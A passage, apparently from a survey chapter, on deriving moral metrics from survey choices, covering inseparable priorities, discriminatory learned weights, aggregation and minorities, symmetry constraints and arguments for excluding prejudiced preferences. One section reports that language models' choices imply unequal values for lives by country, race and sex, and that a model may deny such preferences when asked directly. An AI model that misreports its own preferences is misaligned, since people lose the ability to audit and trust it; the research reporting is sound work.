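Δ(F) = u(F with a chosen here) − u(F with b chosen here)

A priority is perfectly separable if this gap is the same whatever the rule does elsewhere. Saving as many people as possible is perfectly separable, because choosing the larger group is better by the same amount whichever group the rule saves in the other cases. A priority is inseparable if the gap is positive for some rules and negative for others. It is perfectly inseparable if, for some fixed δ > 0, the gap is +δ for half of the rules and −δ for the other half.

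Flanigan and Si prove that standard random-utility models are the special case in which every priority is perfectly separable and nobody is ever undecided. Their simplest example outside these models has two recipients, a and b, and two equally likely cases, each with one good to give away. The four possible rules are aa, ab, ba and bb, where the letters show who gets the first good and who gets the second. The egalitarian priority gives a value of 1 to ab and ba, which share the goods, and 0 to aa and bb.

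| Who gets the second good | Value if a gets the first | Value if b gets the first | Gap in favour of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Two of the four rules give the second good to a and two give it to b, so the four gaps are −1, −1, +1 and +1. The same holds for a question about the second good. The egalitarian priority is therefore perfectly inseparable.

### A priority that leaves no trace

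A respondent who is asked only about the first good has to combine these four gaps into one answer. Flanigan and Si assume that how the respondent combines them depends on the sizes of the gaps and not on which rule produced which gap. One such method is to take the average, which is 0. Any other such method also gives a and b equal support, because swapping a and b reverses the sign of every gap, which leaves the same list of numbers. The egalitarian priority therefore cannot make the answer favour either recipient, however much the respondent cares about it.

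Their theorem generalises this. In a model without indecision, someone with perfectly inseparable priorities gives the same pattern of answers as someone who lacks them and whose other priorities have the same relative weights. The two people can differ only in the overall size of those other weights, which choices cannot distinguish from the size of the errors. A perfectly inseparable priority could therefore make up any share of the person's total weight from 0 to just under 1, and unlimited comparisons of single cases would not narrow that range.

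The rule inferred from the answers can then be very bad by the respondent's own standards. Suppose a is a relative of the respondent, who puts a weight of 0.9 on egalitarianism and 0.1 on favouring family. Egalitarianism has no effect on the answers, so the respondent favours a in both cases, and the fitted model gives both goods to a. Under the respondent's real weights, that rule scores 0.10, while sharing the goods scores 0.95.

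Proportionality, the requirement that each group receive a set share of the benefits, can work in the same way. If a and b belong to different groups and each group should get half, the gaps again cancel exactly. If the target shares are slightly unequal, the gaps no longer cancel, but their average is misleading. Suppose the target is 55% for a's group and 45% for b's, and the value of a rule falls with the squared distance of each share from its target. Giving the first good to a rather than b raises the rule's value by 0.6 if b gets the second good, and lowers it by 0.4 if a does. The average gap is +0.1 in favour of a, and the second question gives the same result. Under a standard model, a should therefore get everything, although the respondent wanted a nearly even split.

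Equal treatment can be perfectly inseparable because it relates two cases, while each question describes only one. Suppose patients a and a′ differ only in race. In one case a competes with b for a kidney, and in another a′ competes with b. Equal treatment requires a to win if a′ wins and to lose if a′ loses, so it gives no guidance to someone who is asked only about a and b.

The theorem depends on conditions that a real survey may not meet. The gaps have to balance exactly, which Flanigan and Si show for small examples but not for these priorities in general. The respondent also has to consider every possible rule equally. Someone who believes that b's group usually loses out under the present system may think mainly of rules with that effect, and a concern for equality will then favour b. The concern then affects the choices, but a standard model will represent it as a weight on belonging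 to b's group and keep applying that weight after the imbalance has disappeared.

The model describes one person's priorities, so it does not settle how to combine the views of people who disagree. The paper also does not measure how many people hold priorities of this kind.

Different questions can avoid the problem. Asking whether both goods should go to a or one to each person would reveal the egalitarian priority at once. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to state their priorities in words and then using those statements to interpret their choices, but they have not yet tested this approach. In their third study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans to choose between whole rules by deciding which of two cars to allow on the road. One car considers only features of the situation, such as how many people are at risk, while the other also considers personal features such as age and sex.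 Of the respondents, 89.9% chose the first car.

### Zero weight and equal treatment

Suppose a survey produces a weight of zero on race. A scoring function with that weight gives the same score to two patients who differ only in race. But the zero does not show that anyone demanded equal treatment, because respondents may have had no view about race, or their opposite preferences may have cancelled out.

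Conversely, people can demand equal treatment and still give answers that imply a nonzero weight. In Bigman and Gray's first study, most people who had to choose saved women, while nearly everyone who could choose equal treatment did so. Flanigan and Si's model suggests one explanation. Wanting a rule that treats men and women equally doesn't give people a reason to pick either in a single case, so even a slight preference for women can decide the answer. A car that applied the resulting weight would save the woman over the man whenever they were otherwise alike.

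An estimated weight of zero can also change with the data. If a new sample gives race a weight of 0.05, a modeller who relies only on the survey will use it. Someone who demands equal treatment will reject that weight however large the sample is. The demand is therefore an admissibility constraint. To learn whether people accept it, researchers have to ask about the rule itself as well as about individual cases.

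## How learned weights come to discriminate

A survey can give race a nonzero weight even if most respondents would reject a rule that counts race. Race is a protected trait, which means a characteristic that a law or principle says must not affect how an institution treats people. A weight is discriminatory if it makes the score depend on a protected trait when everything else about the case stays the same. In a weighted sum, the score can be written as

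s(x, z) = w·x + v·z

where x lists the permitted dimensions and z is 1 for members of a protected group and 0 for everyone else. The weight v is discriminatory unless it is zero, because two patients with the same x will otherwise differ in score by v.

Whether a weight is discriminatory depends on which traits the law or principle protects. Most of the people Freedman and colleagues asked about kidney allocation thought a policy should consider age. A weight on age is not discriminatory on their view, but it is on the view that age must never matter.

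A metric with v = 0 can still leave a group worse off. Suppose it gives 2 points per dependant and 1 point per year of waiting, and members of one group have one dependant fewer on average. The weight on dependants then lowers the group's average score by 2 points. Whether that is unjust depends on whether dependants ought to count, and a better survey can't settle that. (Dependants may also act as a proxy, a permitted variable that carries information about a protected trait.)

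The estimate of a harmless weight can also be wrong. Suppose people value a year of waiting at 1 point, but a flawed survey yields an estimate of 0.5. If members of a group wait four years longer than others on average because they are hard to match, they should gain an average of 4 extra points but gain only 2. Nobody holds a view that disadvantages the group, and better data would remove the problem.

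An auditor can find a discriminatory weight by changing only the protected trait and checking whether the score changes, and can find an unequal effect by comparing the average points each group gets from each dimension. An estimation error shows up only when someone measures the weight again with a better method, and it can hide a discriminatory weight. If officials favoured one race and the analyst leaves race out of the model, the estimated weight on income may absorb the favouritism, as Björkegren and colleagues warned. Changing a patient's recorded race would then leave the score unchanged.

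### Prejudice in the answers

Discrimination enters the weights most directly when the respondents' answers contain it. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a small neural network, with about 104,000 parameters, on several million answers from the Moral Machine. The network's input is little more than the number of each type of character on each side of a dilemma. It correctly predicted 77.1% of answers to dilemmas not in its training data.

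The researchers then generated 20,000 artificial dilemmas to find out what the network had learned. For each type of character, they estimated how much its presence on one side changes the probability that the network favours that side, adjusting for the number of characters on both sides.

| Character | Change in probability |
|---|---|
| Pregnant woman | +0.12 |
| Baby in a stroller | +0.11 |
| Girl | +0.09 |
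| Boy | +0.08 |
| Man, woman | −0.01 to −0.02 |
| Homeless person | −0.04 |
| Cat | −0.05 |
| Old woman | −0.06 |
| Criminal | −0.10 |

The smaller differences deserve some caution. The old woman ranks slightly below the cat, although sparing humans over pets was the strongest preference in the Moral Machine data. The effects are averages over artificial dilemmas, so they depend partly on how the researchers generated those dilemmas.

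Not every effect in the table is discriminatory. The penalty for the old woman is discriminatory if age is a protected attribute, and the penalty for the homeless person is discriminatory if social status is one. The penalty for the criminal concerns past conduct, which some people think is relevant. The bonus for the pregnant woman may come from respondents who counted two lives.

The network's accuracy does not justify these effects, because a model that copies a prejudice predicts prejudiced answers better. If respondents spare an executive over a homeless person 60% of the time, a model that ignores status can do no better than chance on those dilemmas, while one that learns the preference gets 60% right. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that training on people's aggregate preferences passes on cultural biases.

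The respondents might not accept a rule that penalizes the homeless person, since 84.7% of the people in Bigman and Gray's second study chose to treat people equally regardless of social status when they had that option.

Goel and colleagues suggest that developers could remove such effects from a network small enough to inspect. For example, the effect of criminal status arises mostly in one component of the first layer, which a developer could adjust. They did not test this, but in a related experiment they disabled 45 neurons they had identified as computing the network's overall moral scores. Agreement between the network's choices and those scores fell only from 92.1% to 90.8%, so the rest of the network evidently carried most of the same information.

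### What averaging does to a minority

Respondents disagree, so a single metric has to combine their views. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) fitted a separate probit model for each of 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors and then averaged the weights. A car can apply one set of average weights almost instantly in an emergency, when it would have no time to run a million models.

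Each visitor had answered only about 14 questions, too few to determine the 23 weights in their model. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that the individual models may therefore be inaccurate, and note that the hierarchical method of Kim and colleagues eases the problem. Some visitors may also have been poorly informed or careless, but the researchers believe that much of this noise cancels out when the models are combined. Averaging does tend to cancel random errors, which point in different directions, but it preserves a prejudice that most respondents share. People who answer more consistently also get larger weights, so averaging the raw weights gives them more influence.

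The researchers compared the averaged model with a vote among the individual models, in which an option earns more points the higher each model ranks it. The two methods picked the same option in 98.2% of test cases with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. Averaging therefore loses little accuracy as a substitute for voting on each case, but case-by-case voting can itself disadvantage minorities. If the same 70% of voters always agree, they win every vote between two options.

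Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out how a minority fares under averaging. They assume two groups, with identical weights inside each group, and look only at disputes, the cases in which the groups want different outcomes. A set of weights can be drawn as an arrow of length 1, and the angle between two arrows measures disagreement. At 0° the groups agree on every case, and at 180° they disagree on every case. If cases vary equally in all directions, then

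minority's share of disputes = (angle from majority's arrow to average arrow) / (angle between the groups' arrows)

Suppose 70% of respondents care only about a patient's youth and 30% only about waiting time, with both measured in units that make them vary equally. The two groups' arrows are at 90°, and the averaged metric puts a weight of 0.7 on youth and 0.3 on waiting. The groups disagree whenever one patient is younger and the other has waited longer. In these disputes, the averaged metric favours the patient who has waited longer only if the lead in waiting is more than 2.3 (0.7/0.3) times the other patient's lead in youth. That happens in about 26% of disputes, so the minority prevails less often than its 30% share of respondents would suggest.

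The shortfall grows with disagreement. Suppose the minority instead wants older patients to come first, with weights of −0.87 on youth and 0.5 on waiting. The angle between the two groups' arrows is now 150°. The average weights are 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−0.87) = 0.44 on youth and 0.15 on waiting. Youth still counts for almost three times as much as waiting, and the minority wins only 12.5% of disputes. If the groups' weights are exact opposites, the average points the same way as the majority's arrow and the minority never wins.

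Averaging also rewards dishonesty. In the 90° example, the majority could report a weight of 0.90 on youth and −0.43 on waiting, as if a long wait should count against a patient. The average weight on waiting is then 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, which is zero, so the majority gets the metric it wanted. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever both groups settle on reports that neither wants to change, the majority wins every dispute. Moral Machine visitors had little reason to answer dishonestly, but people who knew their answers would set a hospital's policy might do so.

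A minority of respondents can also be a protected group. Suppose disabled people make up 10% of respondents and give disability a weight of zero, while everyone else gives it −0.5. The average weight is −0.45, so the metric discriminates against disabled patients almost as much as if no disabled person had taken part.

### Alternatives to averaging

Other ways of combining weights treat minorities differently. Taking the median of each weight makes it harder for an individual to gain by misreporting, but Feffer and colleagues point out that the majority then wins every dispute in their two-group setting. Drawing one respondent at random and using that person's weights gives each group its proportional share on average, and nobody gains by misreporting. Freedman's simulated kidney exchange similarly draws new weights whenever a patient and donor join. The usual objection is that this leaves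 too much to chance, since two identical patients could get different decisions if the computer drew different respondents.

In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) found a fixed set of weights that avoids the lottery. Their angular mean is the arrow with the smallest total squared angle to everyone's arrows, so each group counts in proportion to its size. In the two-group example, it lies 30% of the way from the majority's arrow to the minority's.

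| Angle between the groups | Minority's share of disputes, ordinary average | Minority's share of disputes, angular mean |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 29.6% | 30% |
| 90° | 25.8% | 30% |
| 150° | 12.5% | 30% |
| 180° | 0% | 30% |

With more than two groups, the guarantee is weaker. Baharav and colleagues prove that, if cases vary equally in every direction, the angular mean agrees with each group on at least its proportional share of *all* pairs in the long run. This standard is easier to meet because it counts pairs on which nobody disagrees. Even the ordinary average agrees with the minority on 63% of all pairs at 90°, and that agreement falls below 30% only when the disagreement is severe (27% at 150°). The guarantee also doesn't apply to each batch of decisions separately. No fixed set of weights could guarantee that, though the gap shrinks as batches grow.

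On real data, the choice of method may matter less than these examples suggest. Baharav and colleagues compared 137 sets of weights from the Moral Machine, 404 from a kidney survey and 19 from a food charity. The average angle between two sets was 21° for the Moral Machine and about 60° for the others, and every method they tried gave nearly the same results. But they treated each set of weights as its own group, so each Moral Machine set was entitled to agreement on only one pair in 137, which almost any method achieves. A bloc that makes up 30% of the population would be entitled to agreement on a much larger share of pairs.

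The methods gave different results when the researchers kept only the two features that produced the most varied disagreement. In the kidney data, the ordinary average gave the worst-treated respondent 0.3 times their proportional entitlement, and the angular mean gave 3.3 times. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) reports a similar pattern for preferences learned from the Moral Machine. Five proportional voting rules spread satisfaction much more evenly than the other rules did, and left people near the bottom more satisfied.

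Proportional influence can still produce discrimination. If the 30% want race to count, a proportional method settles 30% of the disputes their way. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that choosing how to combine people's judgements is a moral decision. Someone who uses the angular mean has decided that minority views deserve a share of the outcomes, but must still decide whether that includes views that violate equal treatment.

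### Whose answers and whose decisions

Even a fair way of combining answers can produce biased weights if the people who answered differ from the people the weights affect. The Moral Machine's visitors chose to take part, and the averaged model of Noothigattu and colleagues gives each visitor one vote, so countries with many visitors dominate. Awad and colleagues found that the preference for sparing the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Taiwan. A car that used the worldwide average there would give youth more weight than local visitors did, which would disadvantage old pedestrians even if the average were accurate for the website's visitors as a whole.

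A small sample can have as much influence. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) trained four open language models on 30 kidney decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on 10 more per person. Accuracy rose in every model, and in Qwen-3-14B it rose from 58% to 77%. The models also began to favour lighter drinkers more often, as the participants had. But most of the human data come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. People elsewhere may think differently about alcohol or dependants, and a model trained on their decisions would then learn different priorities.

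Past decisions can pass on prejudice in the same way. Suppose a committee often chose between a white patient and a black patient who were otherwise equal, and picked the white patient 73% of the time. A logistic model fitted to these decisions would give being white a weight of ln(73/27), or about 1.0. That would equal about ten extra years of life in the earlier kidney example, where each year had a weight of 0.10. More decisions from the same committee would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce the weight.

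### Weights implied by language models

Language models learn from large amounts of text and from people's feedback, and nobody writes down the moral weights that the models' choices imply. Researchers can estimate these weights as they would a person's, by asking the model to choose between described cases.

Dickerson and colleagues gave language models the 28 pairs of kidney patients from the survey by Freedman and colleagues, in which people had given age priority over drinking. Many of the models gave drinking priority over age. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' ages and health. Two other Gemini models matched the human ranking, and two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient.

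A model can disagree with people without discriminating. If age is a protected attribute, the models that put drinking first treated old patients better than the human respondents did. These models may still disadvantage some groups, since a rule that never favours a frequent drinker does the most harm to groups in which frequent drinking is common.

The models also chose much more predictably than people. In a related set of 14 kidney dilemmas, 17.3% of human answers went against the human majority's choice. For the language models, between 0.2% and 6.2% of answers went against a model's own usual choice. Such predictability can turn a mild preference into an absolute one. If 62% of people favour the lighter drinker in some pair, asking a different person each time would still give the other patient the kidney in 38% of cases, whereas a model that has learned the majority's preference and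 always follows it would never do so.

The most widely discussed results concern the value of lives in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving a certain number of people in one country or another, and used a random-utility model to give each outcome a score. For each country they then fitted the curve

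U(N) = a ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives and a and b are constants for that country. The exchange rate between two countries comes from finding the numbers of lives that give equal scores. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. Lives in Pakistan ranked above lives in China, which ranked well above lives in the United States. The researchers note that a model may deny any such preference when someone asks it directly.

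These rates can exaggerate a slight preference. If a is the same for both countries, one Japanese life equals e^((b_J − b_US)/a) American lives, where b_J and b_US are the two countries' constants. A rate of ten requires a gap of 2.3 between the constants when a = 1, but only 0.23 when a = 0.1. A model whose choices barely respond to the number of lives (a small a) can therefore produce an extreme exchange rate from a small difference between countries.

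The choices can also be interpreted in more than one way, because the questions compare states of the world instead of simply asking whom to save. Malaria is common in Nigeria and rare in the United States, so hearing that an American has recovered from it also suggests an outbreak. Someone could prefer the news of a Nigerian's recovery for that reason and still value both lives equally. This explanation works better for particular diseases than for questions about deaths in general.

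Later models gave different results. *LLM Exchange Rates Updated* (Arctotherium, 2025), by a pseudonymous and openly opinionated blogger, repeated the experiment on models available in October 2025. GPT-5's choices implied almost equal values for lives in different countries, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash the highest value was only a third above the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to GPT-4o's pattern.

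In questions about saving people from terminal illness, GPT-5's choices implied that a white person counted for about a twentieth as much as a person of another race. Nearly all the models also favoured women over men, though this gap was usually smaller than the gap by race. Grok 4 Fast was the only model whose choices gave people roughly equal weight across both race and sex.

These gaps depend on the question. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, white people counted for far less than others in questions about terminal illness, but about half as much in questions about years of life adjusted for health. In questions about deaths, Middle Eastern people had the lowest value, though many of the answers were unusable. To save money, Arctotherium tested the models without letting them reason first, so the results may not apply to models that reason before they answer.

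*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) tested whether the weights depend on the task. Five models reasoned briefly before each choice, which was presented either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but exchange rates were much less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. A change of that size could reverse a twofold preference, but not a tenfold one.

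Rewording the question mattered much less than changing the task. In a separate test, the researchers asked models which of two countries had, for example, better "vibes" or a more interesting culture. Changing the task significantly altered Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 22 of 60 comparisons, while paraphrasing the question did so in 3 of 30. All five models leaned more towards richer countries when the question stood alone than on average across the settings. An audit that uses only bare questions could therefore overstate that bias for a model that writes video scripts.

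It is unclear where in training these weights arise. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models from different companies had more similar scores, and suspect that overlapping training text is the cause. Companies may also use similar methods to collect feedback, which could have the same effect.

The newest models that Trhlik and colleagues tested were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4, so their results do not cover the leading models of late 2026. More capable models were not more stable in their sample. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task, and the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the least. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

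## Which symmetries and invariances a moral metric should satisfy

Admissibility constraints cover two kinds of metric that most people would reject: those that favor whichever patient appears first on the screen and those that favor white patients. Favoring the first patient misrepresents every respondent, since nobody thinks position matters, but favoring white patients may accurately reflect some respondents' views, so excluding that preference requires a moral argument.

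### Constraints of coherence

Let P(a over b) be the probability that a model picks patient a when a comes first on the screen, and P(b over a) the probability that it picks b when b comes first. Order symmetry requires

P(a over b) = 1 − P(b over a)

A model that adds 0.4 to the score of whichever patient is listed first violates this symmetry. If two patients are otherwise identical, the logistic formula gives each of them a 60% chance of being chosen when listed first, but those two probabilities should sum to 1.

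Invariance to wording requires that s(r) = s(r′) whenever r and r′ describe the same case. A language model violates this requirement if it scores a treatment higher when the description is "90 of 100 patients survive" than when it is "10 of 100 patients die". It is harder to decide whether two descriptions are of the same case. Bigman and Gray offered respondents the option of a car that treats both groups equally, and Awad and colleagues replied that "indiscriminately kill" would describe the same car. Anyone testing for invariance has to settle such disputes first.

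Invariance to units requires the ranking to stay the same when someone records a dimension on a different scale. If the recorded values of dimension j are multiplied by a positive number c, its weight must be divided by c, because

(w_j / c) × (c x_j) = w_j x_j

A hospital allocating a kidney violates this condition if it scores patients by adding up the numbers in their files. A patient with three dependants and one year of waiting scores 4, and a patient with no dependants and seven years of waiting scores 7. If a clerk converts the waiting times to decades, the scores become 3.1 and 0.7, and the first patient gets the kidney instead. Estimation methods that penalise large weights can cause the same problem, because the penalty on a dimension depends on its units.

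A metric that violates any of these coherence conditions gives different verdicts on the same choice, which is a mistake whatever one's values are. A modeller can therefore impose them without asking anyone's moral opinion. For the same reason, they don't protect against prejudice, since a racist metric can satisfy all of them.

### Constraints with moral content

Anonymity is the condition that it does not matter which person receives which benefit or harm. If W(u₁, u₂) is the value of an outcome in which two people receive benefits u₁ and u₂, anonymity requires

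W(u₁, u₂) = W(u₂, u₁)

and likewise for any reshuffling of a larger group. A hospital that counts benefits to its donors double violates it. Ten years of life for a donor and two for a stranger are worth 2 × 10 + 2 = 22, while two for the donor and ten for the stranger are worth 14.

A moral metric can be coherent without giving everyone equal weight, as a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 shows. He assumed that individuals and an impartial observer all choose rationally under risk, and that the observer prefers any option that someone prefers and nobody opposes. It follows that the observer ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities, with a positive weight on each person. The weights can differ from person to person. Making them equal requires a separate moral assumption of symmetry.

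Anonymity among the people affected is different from anonymity among the people judging. A method of combining respondents' weights treats the judges anonymously if

M(w₁, w₂, ..., w_m)

stays the same however one reorders the m respondents. One person, one vote has this property, yet the voters may use it to adopt a rule that favours white patients. Conversely, one official who ranks all patients by medical need treats the patients alike and gives every other judge no say. The two properties can even pull against each other. Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2021), in *A Human-in-the-loop Framework*, suggest that it may sometimes be right to give more weight to the views of people whom earlier deliberations shut out, or who have more at stake. That would abandon anonymity among the judges for the sake of those whom the decisions affect.

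Invariance to protected traits requires

s(x, z) = s(x, z′)

for any permitted features x and any two values z and z′ of the protected trait. In a weighted sum this means a weight of zero on the trait. Anonymity is not a good substitute. If it forbids only the use of names, it permits a rule that takes a point from every black patient, because the rule names nobody. If it forbids all differences between people, it also rules out giving priority to the sickest. Invariance to protected traits requires a list of the features that must not matter, and leaves the rest open.

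Monotonicity is the condition that more of a stated good never lowers the score. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, write it as

f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every δ > 0

where z is the good in question and x is everything else, which stays fixed. A weighted sum satisfies this if the weight on z is not negative, but more flexible models can easily violate it. Wang and Gupta trained a neural network on 19,064 law students to predict from their admission test scores and college grades who would pass the bar exam. Among applicants with a test score of 15, the network rated a grade average of 2.7 above one of 3.5. A school that used it for admissions would be penalising people for better grades.

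This probably happened because some combinations of grades and scores were rare, so the network fitted noise in the data. A model constrained to be monotonic in both variables was just as accurate on new students, at 94.97% against 94.89% for the network. Wang and Gupta point out, however, that the constraint could reduce accuracy if the test data were themselves biased. For example, if employers in the data discriminated against older applicants, a model that never penalises long experience would predict their decisions less well.

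Monotonicity is partly a requirement of coherence, because it is inconsistent to count grades as a merit and then lower an applicant's score for better grades. But deciding what counts as a good is a moral question. Wang and Gupta also use monotonicity to favour the less fortunate, by requiring that a lower family income never reduce an applicant's score. Someone who thinks income should be irrelevant would reject that use.

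The condition compares only people who are otherwise alike, so it does not guarantee that a disadvantaged group does well on average. Suppose a college gives a score of 0.9 to applicants with many hours of extracurricular activities and 0.3 to those with few, whether they are rich or poor. If 60% of rich applicants and 20% of poor ones have many hours, the average scores are 0.66 and 0.42. Wang and Gupta prove that the rich group's average can be at most C times the poor group's, where C is the largest ratio of the rich group's share to the poor group's share at any level of activity. Here C is 0.6/0.2 = 3, and the actual ratio of the averages is about 1.6.

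Monotonicity also applies to whole outcomes. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) proposes a triage criterion and proves that it never falls when some people become better off and nobody becomes worse off, and that it always rises when everyone becomes better off. The first, weaker guarantee matters for metrics that account for inequality. For example, a rule based only on the worst-off patient's benefit gives the same value to benefits of (2, 5) and (2, 9) years of life. This satisfies the weaker guarantee but ignores the second patient's four extra years.

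### The argument for overruling the data

When survey answers support a weight that a constraint forbids, someone has to say why the constraint should win. The main argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some judgements in the data express hostility towards a group, or treat its members as worth less than other people.
2. Such judgements have no claim to influence how an institution treats anyone.
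3. A metric should reflect only judgements that have such a claim.
4. The metric must therefore exclude the influence of hostile and demeaning judgements, however many people share them.

Some survey answers are almost certainly hostile, though a single choice rarely proves it. The premise that such judgements have no claim to count needs the most defence. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang (2000) reviews the defences that philosophers and economists have offered within utilitarianism. Utilitarianism faces the problem most plainly because it adds up everyone's satisfactions, so if enough people would enjoy the removal of a minority they despise, removing it would increase total satisfaction.

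The philosopher R. M. Hare replied that no actual majority hates anyone intensely enough for this to happen. Chang answers that a larger majority can make up for weaker hatred. Suppose each of ten victims loses 1,000 units of welfare by being removed, and each bigot gains 1 unit of satisfaction. Then the satisfaction of 10,001 bigots outweighs the victims' loss. If their satisfaction counts at a hundredth of its strength, just over a million bigots are enough. Only giving it zero weight protects the minority against a majority of any size. Likewise, reducing the influence of prejudiced answers in a survey shrinks the weight on race but does not remove it.

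Harsanyi gave zero weight to preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice in his measure of social welfare, because he thought our obligations to satisfy one another's preferences rest on general goodwill. As Chang explains, goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help that person hurt someone else out of malice. The malicious person's other preferences still count in full.

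Ronald Dworkin held that the only preferences that should count are personal ones, which concern one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities. He excluded external preferences, which concern what other people get. A white applicant might favour a segregated law school because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Suppose two patients want the same kidney equally badly, and sixty onlookers want patient A to get it because patient B is black. The personal preferences tie at one each, but adding the external ones makes the total 61 to 1 for A, so B's chances depend on how much strangers respect B.

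Dworkin called this double counting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring the sixty would be undercounting, and would fail to respect *them*. Chang agrees that the phrase "double counting" assumes what it is supposed to show, and notes that Dworkin later described it as a summary of his argument, not the argument itself. Chang finds a better reason for excluding such preferences. We add up preferences to give everyone equal concern, and counting a preference that denies some people equal concern defeats that purpose.

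This reasoning also applies to partiality without hatred. Someone may favour patients of their own ethnic group only because they sympathise with them more readily. Harsanyi at first counted such sympathies but later accepted Dworkin's exclusion of all external preferences.

Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, distinguishes two ways of keeping objectionable preferences from affecting a decision. An output filter, such as a constitutional right, blocks certain results. An input filter excludes certain preferences from the count. Goodin favours input filters because a state shows people disrespect when it solemnly counts their neighbours' contempt for them, even if a right then blocks the result.

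Input filters are hard to apply to a moral metric. A researcher who wanted to discard prejudiced answers would have to know why each respondent chose one patient over another. Hiding race from respondents is simpler, but they can still react to other features that suggest it. Forcing the weight on race to zero is an output filter, and it requires no knowledge of motives. Dworkin made a similar argument for rights. A democracy cannot tell from votes which part of a voter's preference is personal and which is external, so it needs rights to block decisions that probably rest on the external part.

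### Whether the argument applies to moral judgements

Harsanyi and Dworkin were writing about preferences, and utilitarians treat satisfying a preference as a benefit to the person who has it. Someone who says that the sicker patient should get the kidney is giving an opinion, not asking for a benefit, so the reasons for refusing to satisfy a spiteful wish may not apply. Dworkin's distinction would also exclude far too much, because almost every answer in a survey about strangers concerns what other people get.

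The argument therefore needs a narrower test for judgements. Researchers ask the public about kidney allocation because they assume that everyone's view should be heard and every patient's life matters. A judgement that some patients matter less because of their race contradicts that assumption, while a judgement that the sickest should come first does not. Chang makes the related point that utilitarians who count other people's political convictions may sacrifice some people's interests because a theory is popular, even though they themselves think it is false.

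The narrower test leaves hard cases. Chang cites the legal philosopher Larry Alexander, who observes that a person can think certain roles are immoral for women without thinking that women are worth less than men. A metric that reflected this belief would discriminate by sex, but the judgement behind it need not be hostile or rank one sex above the other. Excluding such a judgement requires a principle of equal treatment that doesn't depend on bad motives.

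### Asking people which traits are irrelevant

The people whose judgements supply a metric's weights can also be asked which traits it must ignore, so that the choice isn't left to the modeller. Yaghini and colleagues tried this with 90 online workers, who each answered 55 questions about criminal defendants.

Participants first answered five questions about whether it was ethically acceptable for race, gender, age, the seriousness of the charge and the number of prior offences to affect the decision a defendant receives. They then compared pairs of defendants, judging in 25 questions which of the two deserved more lenience and in the last 25 which would benefit more from the decision they got. The researchers fitted one probit model to the answers about lenience, to estimate how much each feature adds to what a defendant deserves, and another to the answers about benefit.

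They combined the answers into a principle of equality of opportunity. Let c stand for a person's morally irrelevant circumstances, such as race, and d for how deserving the person is. The principle requires that people with the same d face the same distribution of benefits, whatever their c. A trait belongs to c if more than half of the participants call it irrelevant.

Most participants strongly believed that race should not matter. On balance, participants said the same about gender, but with less confidence. They accepted prior offences, the charge and, more weakly, age as relevant. But race and gender both affected their choices when they compared defendants.

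| Feature of the defendant | Average weight on deserving lenience |
|---|---|
| Not white | +0.11 |
| Male | −0.19 |
| Under 25 | +0.13 |
| Charged with a felony | −0.46 |
| Each prior offence | −0.25 |
| Will reoffend within two years | −0.41 |

The weight on race favours non-white defendants, so hostility towards them is an unlikely explanation. Some participants wrote that a biased justice system gives certain groups longer criminal records, and they may have been correcting for this. Liberal participants had an average weight of 0.16 on race and conservatives 0.01. The argument about hostile judgements gives no reason to remove a weight of this kind, but invariance to race would remove it too. Anyone who imposes that constraint has to justify removing corrections for bias along with hostile judgements.

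One defence is that the participants endorsed the constraint themselves. Goodin argues that respecting people's preferences can include respecting their preferences about their own preferences, as when a smoker wishes not to want cigarettes. A respondent who says that race should not matter, and then gives it weight, has little reason to object if the metric follows the stated principle. The principle may also be the better evidence, since Flanigan and Si proved that a commitment to equal treatment can be undetectable in choices between individuals.

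But the procedure does not enforce the principle. Yaghini and colleagues classify race as an irrelevant circumstance but leave it in the formula for what a defendant deserves. Two defendants with identical records but different races then count as deserving different treatment. To make the metric invariant, someone has to decide that the answers about principles override the answers about cases.

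Asking people also works only if their answers are acceptable. One participant said race was "absolutely" relevant because, in their view, some races are more likely to reoffend. The 90 participants were 73% white, 9% African-American and 65% liberal, and in another sample most people might agree with that view. Yaghini and colleagues say that a simple majority should not settle the rights of a minority, and that there must be ways to overrule opinions that violate basic rights or reflect harmful stereotypes. So a survey can inform the list of irrelevant traits, but a legislature, court or other accountable body must make the final decision. If the metric has no such constraint, the majority in the sample decides which traits are relevant.

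### What is left for the data to settle

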